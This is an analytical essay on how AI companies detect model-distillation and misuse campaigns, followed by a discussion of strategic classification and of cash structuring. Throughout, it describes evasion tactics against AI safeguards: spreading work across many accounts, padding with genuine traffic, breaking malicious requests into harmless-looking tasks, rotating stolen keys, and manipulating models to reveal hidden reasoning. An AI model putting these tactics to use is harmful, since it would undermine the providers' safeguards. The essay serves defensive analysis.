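The labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it in bulk. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which Anthropic says made detection harder. The unrelated requests serve as padding across the network, and the labs don't pay for them because the other customers do. This padding is also hard to recognise because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes. But a reseller would have this traffic anyway, so the mixture may be partly a by-product of the business.

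Anthropic doesn't say what share of the traffic was distillation, or whether individual accounts sent both distillation requests and customers' requests. If they did, the customers' requests made distillation a smaller share of each account's record. If each account sent only one kind, the mixing would hide the campaign only from a test of the whole network's traffic.

### Alibaba

In a June 10, 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

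Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports a much larger total of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, but at least 122 million of these exchanges can't have been in the June count. If they all came after June 5, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, up from 640,000 before. That is possible, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Otherwise, Anthropic's first count missed traffic that it later attributed to Alibaba. Either way, the campaign continued for weeks after Anthropic had named Alibaba as the company behind it.

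Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve. Keeping a separate pool limits the damage from an exposed account, provided the service can't link the two pools. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking accounts to the same proxy network didn't establish which lab was using them.

### Exchanges per account

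The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table shows how heavily some of them used each account. The figures are approximate, and several of the company's totals are minimums.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | – |
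| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| Zhipu, one extraction pipeline | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |

Six requests a day is light use for a person, so a volume limit low enough to catch Moonshot's relay would also catch many ordinary customers. Even 860 a day isn't conclusive, because a coding agent can send hundreds of requests while working on one person's project.

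Some accounts were used much more heavily than others. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the average for the three labs together.

You also can't tell from an average whether an operator used 25,000 accounts lightly for 45 days or used a few thousand at a time heavily and replaced them as they were banned. Only the first is splitting work to stay under a limit. Alibaba's campaign looks more like the second, since about 3,500 accounts carried its traffic at the peak. But this is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the 25,000 accounts in the letter relate to the two pools in the later report.

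### When the requests are genuine

Moonshot's relay would have been hard to recognise from the content of the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. They had real tasks, and a request for help with a program looks the same whether or not someone later trains a model on the answer.

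SenseTime didn't need an account for some of its data because it bought transcripts from vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. In these cases, a detector at Anthropic can look for the intermediary, but the lab that ends up with the data may never appear in Anthropic's records.

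Attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning are easier to spot. Models often work through a problem before answering, and Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the full text of that reasoning. One lab sent over 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting it. Repeated trial and error of this kind also helped Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor. Most of the lab's attempts failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

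### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI also found a campaign that began in early July 2026 and targeted hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

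In November, OpenAI published a broader report on its defences. The company bans whole networks of coordinated accounts at once, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The bans cover thousands of accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, and rose noticeably over the summer. OpenAI says it wants to make copying its models slower and more expensive, and to leave copiers with less data.

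When a company bans whole networks, the operator loses more for each account exposed, but the number of bans is a poor measure of success. An operator who loses 5,000 accounts, replaces them and loses the replacements adds 10,000 bans to the total and may still be collecting data. Bans could rise because detection improved, copying increased or operators replaced accounts faster.

OpenAI has also tried to make each exchange less useful to copiers by hiding the model's full reasoning and showing users only summaries and final answers. To test how much this matters, it trained two student models from the same base model. One learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning, the other from the summaries and final answers. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After a little further training by trial and error, the first still led when both students could use the most computing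 power on each problem, but the second was slightly ahead when both could use only a little. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes stolen exchanges less useful, but they still have substantial value for training.

OpenAI then had six AI models attack its defences. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning from an earlier turn of a conversation fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 also reported this drop in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). For the current turn, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts succeed independently, a 0.2% rate means about 500 attempts per success instead of two. Operators would need far more traffic to get the same data, which should also make their accounts easier to detect. The rate could rise again if someone finds a method that the six models didn't try.

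Anthropic made similar changes. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and new API accounts using Fable 5.1 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation that the reasoning depends on. Anthropic can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

Google reported a smaller case in February 2026, in which one campaign sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts to draw out its reasoning, according to Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026). At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude that many prompts in under an hour. Google blocked the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* adds that Google uses real-time defences meant to make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, and that it may take legal action.

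### The dispute over the accusations

In April 2026, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. China called the accusations slander, according to uptospeed's *US boos distillation-style AI IP theft, China denies allegations*, a summary of an Ars Technica story. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American labs are treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat. This objection concerns what to call the practice and doesn't settle whether the accused actors used proxy accounts.

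The evidence for who was behind the campaigns varies. Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans. Both pieces of evidence are more specific than a shared network address, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records.

The companies making these accusations also stand to benefit from them. Anthropic used the February campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and OpenAI's November report backed three bills in Congress. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, warned against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft. The account counts could be accurate even if the companies overstate how much the copying helped.

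### Misuse for harm

People who want help with an attack or a weapon usually need far fewer exchanges than people copying a model. Anthropic studied cyber misuse using 832 accounts it had banned over a year, a sixth of the number in Alibaba's first pool. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts and human investigators found others.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. AI CERTs also reports that researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. An agent that carries out most of the steps lets a small team run a large operation, so the number of accounts may be a poor measure of how serious the misuse is.

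Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose notable cases, not typical ones. Many involved a single account, including that of a consultant who built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Others involved several accounts or an actor who came back:

| Case | Accounts | How Anthropic found it | What happened next |
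|---|---|---|---|
| Fake political news in Bangladesh | 29, all run by one person | Internal investigation | Bans, plus detectors for the person's return |
| Surveillance tools in Iran | 16, run by two linked units | Not stated | Bans on the accounts and their organisations |
| Software for an attack-drone swarm in Russia | 9, of which 8 did only ordinary work | Internal investigation | Bans |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI about a returning actor | Ban, plus a detector for the same behaviour |
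| Platform serving virologists in unsupported regions | Number not given | A classifier blocked a grant application | Bans, but the operator was back within days |

The Bangladesh case is a clear example of splitting work across accounts. Anthropic says the user rotated accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. A program produced the material in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The known output is about 100 batches, or only three or four per account on average.

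The Russian case shows how linking accounts can make misuse harder to detect if the service then averages their scores. The ordinary work on eight accounts would have diluted the weapons work on the ninth. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, which presumably included the eight with no weapons work.

Another Iranian operation used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single user, to build phishing pages and malware, and broke the work into web-development tasks that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the actor spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

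One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on other customers' stolen API keys (codes that give a program access to the model). The hacker rotated the keys, which blended the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Members of a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Some harmful operations do need as much volume as distillation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was telling customers they were talking to humans. Most of the studio's Claude accounts came through proxy networks, which Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch.

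### Coming back after a ban

The best-documented return involved the virology platform. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so the content of most requests wasn't available for later review. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm.

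After one blocked message exposed the whole platform, Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partners that didn't retain data. Meanwhile, the operator changed the software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

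In the Kenyan case, the warning went in the opposite direction. OpenAI saw someone return to its service and warned Anthropic, which found a related operation on Claude. A user can split work across companies as well as accounts, and then no single company's records will show all of it.

A ban may also come after the useful work is done. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile-guidance software had already built simulation tools that ran without the model. The Malian surveillance platform used models on local computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

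### How much goes undetected?

Three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but their operators repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. Anthropic learned of another case from outside investigators. Disclosed cases probably over-represent careless users and large campaigns, because these are easier to find.

Counts of disrupted operations don't correct for this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports disrupting over 40 networks since February 2024, but recall can't be calculated without knowing how many escaped. The recall figures OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 came from a test set, where the right answers were known in advance.

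The companies could roughly estimate what share of operations they catch by comparing cases. Suppose OpenAI independently found 50 operations that had also used Claude, and Anthropic had already caught 30 of them. That would suggest Anthropic catches about 60% of operations of this kind. The estimate would be too high if the same mistakes exposed an operation to both companies, as they often would. The companies already exchange tips and technical indicators, so they would mainly need to record what each had found before the other told it.

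## What rule should a screener use when users respond to it?

The operators in these cases switched accounts, changed suppliers and rerouted requests once a company acted against them. A rule tuned on last month's accounts can therefore do badly next month, because users have reacted to it. Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a rule when users will react to it.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the basic model. Their opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In general:

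1. The screener publishes a rule *f*, which either passes a record (+1) or flags it (−1).
2. A user with true record *x* presents a record *x*′, chosen to make *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) as large as possible, where *c* is the cost of the change.
3. The screener succeeds if its verdict on *x*′ is the right one for *x*.

The screener moves first and knows *c*, so it can work out how each user would respond to any rule before picking one. A user who already passes changes nothing. For a user who would fail, going from −1 to +1 is worth 2 units, so they change the record only if that costs less than 2.

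### A worked example

Suppose each account has a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and all misusers score above 40 while all honest users score below it. Lowering a score by one point uses up 5% of the benefit of passing, so nobody will lower theirs by more than 20 points.

A cut-off of 40 would make no mistakes if users didn't respond to it, but misusers who score up to 60 lower their scores to 40 and pass. With a cut-off of 20, every misuser would have to lower their score by more than 20 points, which isn't worth the effort, so none of them does. However, honest users who score between 20 and 40 now have to lower their scores to pass. For one who scores 30, the effort of lowering it by 10 points cancels half the benefit of passing.

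The table shows the cut-offs in between, assuming honest users are spread evenly from 0 to 40 and misusers evenly from 40 to 100.

| Cut-off | Misusers who pass | Honest users who must pay | Average cost per honest user, as a share of the value of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 35 | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| 30 | 17% | 25% | 6% |
| 25 | 8% | 38% | 14% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Lowering the cut-off from 40 to 30 stops as many misusers as lowering it from 30 to 20, but the second step places three times as much burden on honest users, because it affects more of them and adds to the burden on those already affected.

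The tradeoff looks worse when misusers are rare. In the earlier service with 100 misusers among a million accounts, lowering the cutoff from 40 to 30 would stop about 17 more misusers but burden 250,000 honest people. Real honest users would mostly have low scores, but even if only 1% of them fell between 30 and 40, the change would burden about 10,000 people.

Honest users may also not respond, since most don't know how close they are to a cut-off. The third column then becomes the false-positive rate, and a cut-off of 20 flags half of all honest users. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, assume that only spammers respond. They object to spam filters that reach their best accuracy only if legitimate senders rewrite their emails too. The same objection applies to account-level detectors, because honest users shouldn't have to manage a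 suspicion score.

### What the screener's gain costs everyone else

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average, over people who deserve to pass, of the least they would have to spend to do so:

*B*(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ that pass | the person deserves to pass ].

The ordinary cut-off is the one that works best when users don't respond. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any cut-off that is more accurate once users do respond also raises the social burden. In the example, the ordinary cut-off is 40 and the most accurate one once users respond is 20. They argue that the right choice usually lies between the two, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

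The burden also falls unevenly, because some honest people start closer to the cut-off and some find it harder to change their record. Milli and colleagues show that a stricter rule widens the gap in both cases. They illustrate the first case with 301,536 US credit scores, in which black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. On an AI service, a security researcher would start closer to the cut-off than a novelist, and someone on a free plan with a message limit would find it harder to build up a reassuring history.

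Milli and colleagues also suggest limiting the burden by starting with the ordinary cut-off and tightening it only as users learn to game the rule. As an example of such learning, they cite a group of self-published romance authors who swapped tips in private chats on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. A screener that took this approach would burden users with a stricter cut-off only when there was some evidence of gaming.

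### Which features deserve weight

Real records have many features, and some are much easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a near-optimal rule when each feature takes its own fixed amount of effort per unit to change. The rule weights each feature in proportion to that effort.

The weights don't depend on how well a feature predicts misuse. Suppose a spam filter gave message length a lot of weight. Spammers would earn all the points they needed by writing longer messages, because that would take the least effort per point. When the weights match the effort needed to change each feature, a point takes the same effort whichever feature the user changes. The screener then needs its labelled examples only to decide where to put the cut-off.

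Hardt and colleagues tested their rule on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave links a weight of 1 because spammers lose a lot by removing a link, which is often the point of the message. They gave the number of reviews a user had posted a weight of only 0.1, since anyone can post more. The rule therefore handles padding by mostly ignoring the volume of activity. It beat a standard classifier even when users did only a little gaming and the assumed weights were somewhat wrong. But the researchers chose the weights themselves and describe the values as rather arbitrary, so the test provides little evidence about what real spammers would give up to avoid detection.

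A rule based only on how hard each signal is to fake also throws away useful evidence if users game less than expected. A mixture of the two sets of weights was more accurate than either alone in many of the settings tested. Mixing them seems a sensible starting point for a service that already has a working detector.

Hardt and colleagues proved that with more complicated costs, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), it is also hard in general to find a rule that no small change would improve. Neither result rules out finding a good rule for a particular service, but a screener shouldn't expect a general-purpose method for doing so.

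### Where padding and splitting strain the model

In the model, a user has one record and can change it with effort. Padding is unusual because it adds new evidence but leaves the original evidence unchanged. How much padding a user needs to lower their score depends on the aggregation rule. To halve an average, the user has to double the length of the history. Under a monotone rule, added evidence never lowers the score, so padding is effectively useless.

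The screener therefore partly sets *c*, the effort a user needs to change their features, which Hardt and colleagues treat as given. This is a good argument for monotone rules, but the effort of padding also differs between users in a way the model doesn't capture well. A heavy user who has sent thousands of ordinary messages, whether honest or not, benefits from a long history without having to pad it.

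Splitting is a bigger problem because the model gives each user one identity. Take a misuser who scores 100 in the worked example. With one account and a cut-off of 40, the misuser would have to lower the score by 60 points to pass, which would cost three times what passing is worth. Now suppose the score adds up misuse, so that it can be divided among accounts, and each extra account costs 10% of the value of the job. Three accounts with about 33 points each would all pass, and the two extra accounts would cost only 20% of the job's value.

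Lowering the cut-off doesn't help much against splitting. At a cut-off of 20, which stopped every misuser in the one-account model, this user needs five accounts and pays 40%. To make splitting unprofitable, the screener would have to set the cut-off below 10, which three quarters of honest users would exceed. Raising the price of an extra account to 25% would also make splitting unprofitable, even at a cut-off of 20. So a screener will often deter splitting better by making accounts more expensive or linking them than by lowering the cut-off.

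### An experiment in Kenya

All this assumes the screener knows how hard manipulation is for users. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much like the apps lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets a loan.

The app paid participants a flat amount in some weeks and paid them for one behaviour in others, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the changes in behaviour to estimate how much it costs to change each feature. They assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs ½*kd*², where *k* measures how hard it is to change, so someone who earns *r* cents per unit will change it by *r*/*k* units.

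Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list these costs for dozens of behaviours in their online appendix. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Behaviour | Cost *k* | Weekly change if each one earned a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Number of people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 more |

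People can change their volume of activity more easily than features that depend on many other people. But incoming texts were nearly as easy to change as outgoing ones, presumably because people can ask a friend to text them. A harmless message to an AI service is probably closer to a text than to a phone call in this respect. Some people were also much better at gaming than others. The person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th.

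In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a particular group, such as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a manipulation-aware one, and either showed them the formula or told them only the goal. To predict income, the standard rule subtracted 0.40 cents for every text sent and added 0.63 cents for every call made. The manipulation-aware rule cut the weight on texts by almost three quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%.

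The next table gives the typical error across all the traits tested. The error is the gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the person's true trait.

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Goal known, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the manipulation-aware rule had an 11% smaller error than the standard rule, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5%, which could easily be chance. When nobody was gaming, the manipulation-aware rule had only about 2% more error. Compared with keeping a standard rule hidden, disclosing the formula raised the error by 23% if the service kept the standard rule and by 9.3% if it switched to the manipulation-aware one. *Manipulation-Proof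 Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported about 8% instead of 9.3%.

The experiment is good evidence that measuring how difficult it is for users to change their behavior can improve a rule, but an AI service faces a harder problem. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule was a good detector. The participants were ordinary people with a few dollars at stake, whereas a service has to detect a small group of determined misusers. A service also can't reasonably pay its customers to try to get misuse past its detector.

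There are cheaper ways to estimate costs. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments, and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses did substantially better than the standard rule on one of two traits and about the same on the other. The researchers also suggest using market prices, which for splitting could be the phone verification prices described earlier.

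### Retraining, and users who misjudge

Many services skip the cost estimates and retrain the detector on recent data whenever it gets worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case they designed to make manipulation very damaging. The standard rule relied on one easily changed feature and failed when users changed it. The retrained rule relied on other features, users changed those instead, and the next retraining brought back the first rule, so the process never settled. Each new rule looked accurate on its training data, so a service that tested only on past data would have missed the problem. With costs from the Kenyan experiment, retraining did almost as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but then got worse again.

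Better learning methods take into account that users would have behaved differently under a different rule. Dong and colleagues give such a method for a screener that knows neither how much effort users need to change their records nor what their true records are. Under a broad range of assumptions about that effort, the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule. Honest users help the screener learn because they don't respond to the rule, so it sees their true records.

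The number of ways users can change their records limits how fast a screener can learn. When users don't game it, a screener that knows one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect can find that rule with about ten mistakes, by following the majority of the remaining candidates and discarding those that were wrong. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, show that this method can fail in every round once users respond. If a user can turn one record into any of Δ others, any method that doesn't use randomness can be forced into at least Δ − 1 mistakes. Padding and rewording give users a great many options, which is another reason to choose features that are hard to change.

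Users may also respond less or more than a rational person would. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, describe two ways this can make a rule fail. In over-defence, the screener guards against gaming that never happens. If misusers in the worked example would lower their scores by only 10 points, a cut-off of 30 would stop them all, and a cut-off of 20 would burden more honest users without stopping any more misusers. In under-defence, users go further than expected. If misusers would lower their scores by 30 points, perhaps because they overestimate their chances, those who score up to 50 would pass even at a cut-off of 20.

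The Kenyan results look more like the first case. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule once people could see the formula, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed the rule much less than predicted. A screener that used such a model to set its cut-off could easily be too strict.

### Does it help to hide the rule?

In Kenya, hiding the formula reduced gaming. Participants who knew only the goal changed the relevant behaviours in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% when they saw the formula. As long as it stayed secret, the standard rule had a smaller error ($3.78) than the manipulation-aware rule had when disclosed ($4.13).

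But secrecy may not last. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its verdicts. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a scammer who studied a lender's secret loan approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Having several accounts helps a user learn the rule as well as get around it. A screener that relies on secrecy also gets little warning, because everything looks fine until someone works out the rule. Choosing a rule that would work reasonably well even if users knew it, and still keeping the details private, is safer.

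Secrecy can also reduce a screener's accuracy under certain conditions, which Ghalme and colleagues identified, according to a summary by Ahmadi and colleagues. In the worked example, though, a wrong guess in either direction helps the screener. Suppose the cut-off is 40. If misusers think it is 30, only those who score up to 50 find it worthwhile to lower their scores, so 17% of misusers pass instead of 33%. If they think it is 50, they don't lower their scores far enough and none of them pass.

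Hiding a cut-off of 20, by contrast, gains nothing, because no misuser would pass even if everyone knew it. It also hurts honest users between 20 and 40, who need to know the cut-off to clear themselves. If they think it is 40, they do nothing and the screener flags them all. Secrecy works well only with a lenient rule that honest users can pass without adapting.

A service can help honest users by telling them what conduct is off limits and how to explain unusual work, without publishing the screener's weights or cut-off.

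### Random cut-offs

A screener can also randomize its verdicts and publish the probabilities, hiding only the result of each draw. Ahmadi and colleagues report that Braverman and Garg studied this for records with a single feature. Braverman and Garg found that random verdicts and noise in the feature can each improve accuracy, and that under the best random rule users are better off not manipulating their records.

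The worked example shows why. Suppose the screener draws each account's cut-off at random from between 40 and 60, after the user has acted. Honest users always pass. A misuser with a score of 50 passes half the time. Lowering the score by one point raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points but uses up 5% of the value of passing, so the misuser gains nothing. Misusers with scores between 40 and 60 therefore keep them and pass half the time on average. In total, 17% of misusers pass, half as many as with a fixed cut-off of 40, and honest users lose nothing. A fixed cut-off would have to drop to 30 to let through as few misusers.

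A random cut-off works only if the draw stays secret. If misusers could see their cut-off before acting, they would pass whenever they scored no more than 20 points above it. On average, half of them would get through, which is worse than the 33% with a fixed cut-off of 40.

Ahmadi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a screener learns over time while an adversary chooses which users arrive. The screener can't avoid making extra mistakes at a steady rate if users respond only to the odds of each rule being drawn, but that rate can fall towards zero if they see the drawn rule before responding. Drawing the rule at random keeps the adversary from sending the user each rule handles worst, and showing users the drawn rule lets honest ones adapt to it. This result differs from the worked example because of what the screener knows and whether honest users respond.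 A service with stable traffic, a fair idea of costs and honest users who mostly ignore the rule is closer to the worked example, so it has more reason to hide which rule it has drawn.

Splitting work across accounts also weakens random rules. If each account gets its own random draw, a misuser with a 50% chance of passing on each account who repeats the same work on five accounts has a 97% chance that at least one passes. Using one draw for all of a person's accounts would prevent this, but the service would first have to link them. Keeping the same draw for a long time also gives the user more chances to work out what it is.

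## What happened when banks and filters for spam, malware and fraud were gamed?

Banks, email providers, antivirus companies and review sites faced padding and splitting long before AI companies did. They tried most of the defences described so far, including adding up each person's activity, retraining, monotone rules and linking accounts.

### Cash reporting in the United States

US banks, casinos and money transfer businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A customer can avoid a report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring.

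Since 1987, banks have had to add up all the cash transactions they know were made by or for the same person in a business day, even at different branches. This daily total misses deposits spread over several days. In 1992, Congress authorised a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which relies partly on the bank's judgement and covers patterns such as repeated deposits just under the reporting threshold.

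Linking transactions to people was hard. Some banks told GAO they identify everyone who handles cash, while others do so only from $500 up, or only above $10,000. Linking too many transactions also causes problems. One large bank had come across reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators said large reports combining unrelated transactions make it difficult to trace the money.

Congress also made structuring a crime, even when the money is legal. According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), the government has to prove that a person split up transactions, knew that banks must report large ones and meant to avoid a report. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress then removed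 that requirement by taking the word "willfully" out of the statute.

### How well the reports work

Financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Nearly all the law enforcement agencies in GAO's survey used the cash reports and considered them important. Yet over ten years they used FinCEN's database to open only about 5.4% of those reports. Both findings make sense if investigators mainly look up people they already suspect.

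Suspicious activity reports start cases far more often than cash reports do. Among IRS investigations that began with a filing of this sort, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report (IRS, 2026). Given how many of each are filed, a suspicious activity report is roughly 40 times as likely to start an IRS case. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the $10,000 threshold, because some people give themselves away by trying to stay under it, and a run of $9,900 deposits is suspicious only because the threshold exists.

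It is harder to say whether the whole system is worth its cost. The IRS reports a 98% conviction rate in cases that used these filings, but its investigators search the filings in 94% of their cases, which leaves few others for comparison. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the law doesn't work, but also complains that FinCEN withheld much of the data needed to judge it. None of these figures measures recall, since nobody knows how much structured cash the banks miss.

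### Whom the structuring law caught

TIGTA audited a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property, mainly because of structuring, through a civil process that needs no criminal conviction. The auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases. The source was legal in 252 of them (91%), and the IRS had found tax violations in only 21 of those. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. The government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases with no other offence.

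Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed owners only after taking the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, but in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took her case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

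Many of these owners may well have broken the law, since deliberately staying under $10,000 is illegal whatever the reason. But the seizure programme was supposed to disrupt criminal enterprises. By that standard, its precision was about 9%, or 17% if the tax violations count. In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year.

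### Moving the threshold

Inflation has made the cash rule much stricter because the threshold has stayed at $10,000. The original $10,000 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and GAO estimates that a threshold at that level would have cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90%.

A January 2026 bill text published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That would probably spare many honest shopkeepers, but it would also make a long-standing account more valuable to a criminal who can buy or borrow one, as with the established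 AI accounts described earlier.

In March 2025, the Treasury instead lowered the threshold to $200 for money transfer and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border (American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border*). The current order runs until March 1, 2027, and sets the threshold at $1,000 in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

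Lowering the reporting threshold makes splitting more work. Someone can move $50,000 in five unreported transactions under the national rule, but needs more than 50 under the current border order and more than 250 under the 2025 one. But a low threshold also means reporting anyone who sends a few hundred dollars in cash to relatives.

### Innocent words in spam

Spam filters of the early 2000s added up the evidence in a message word by word. A common type, called naive Bayes, computes

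score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

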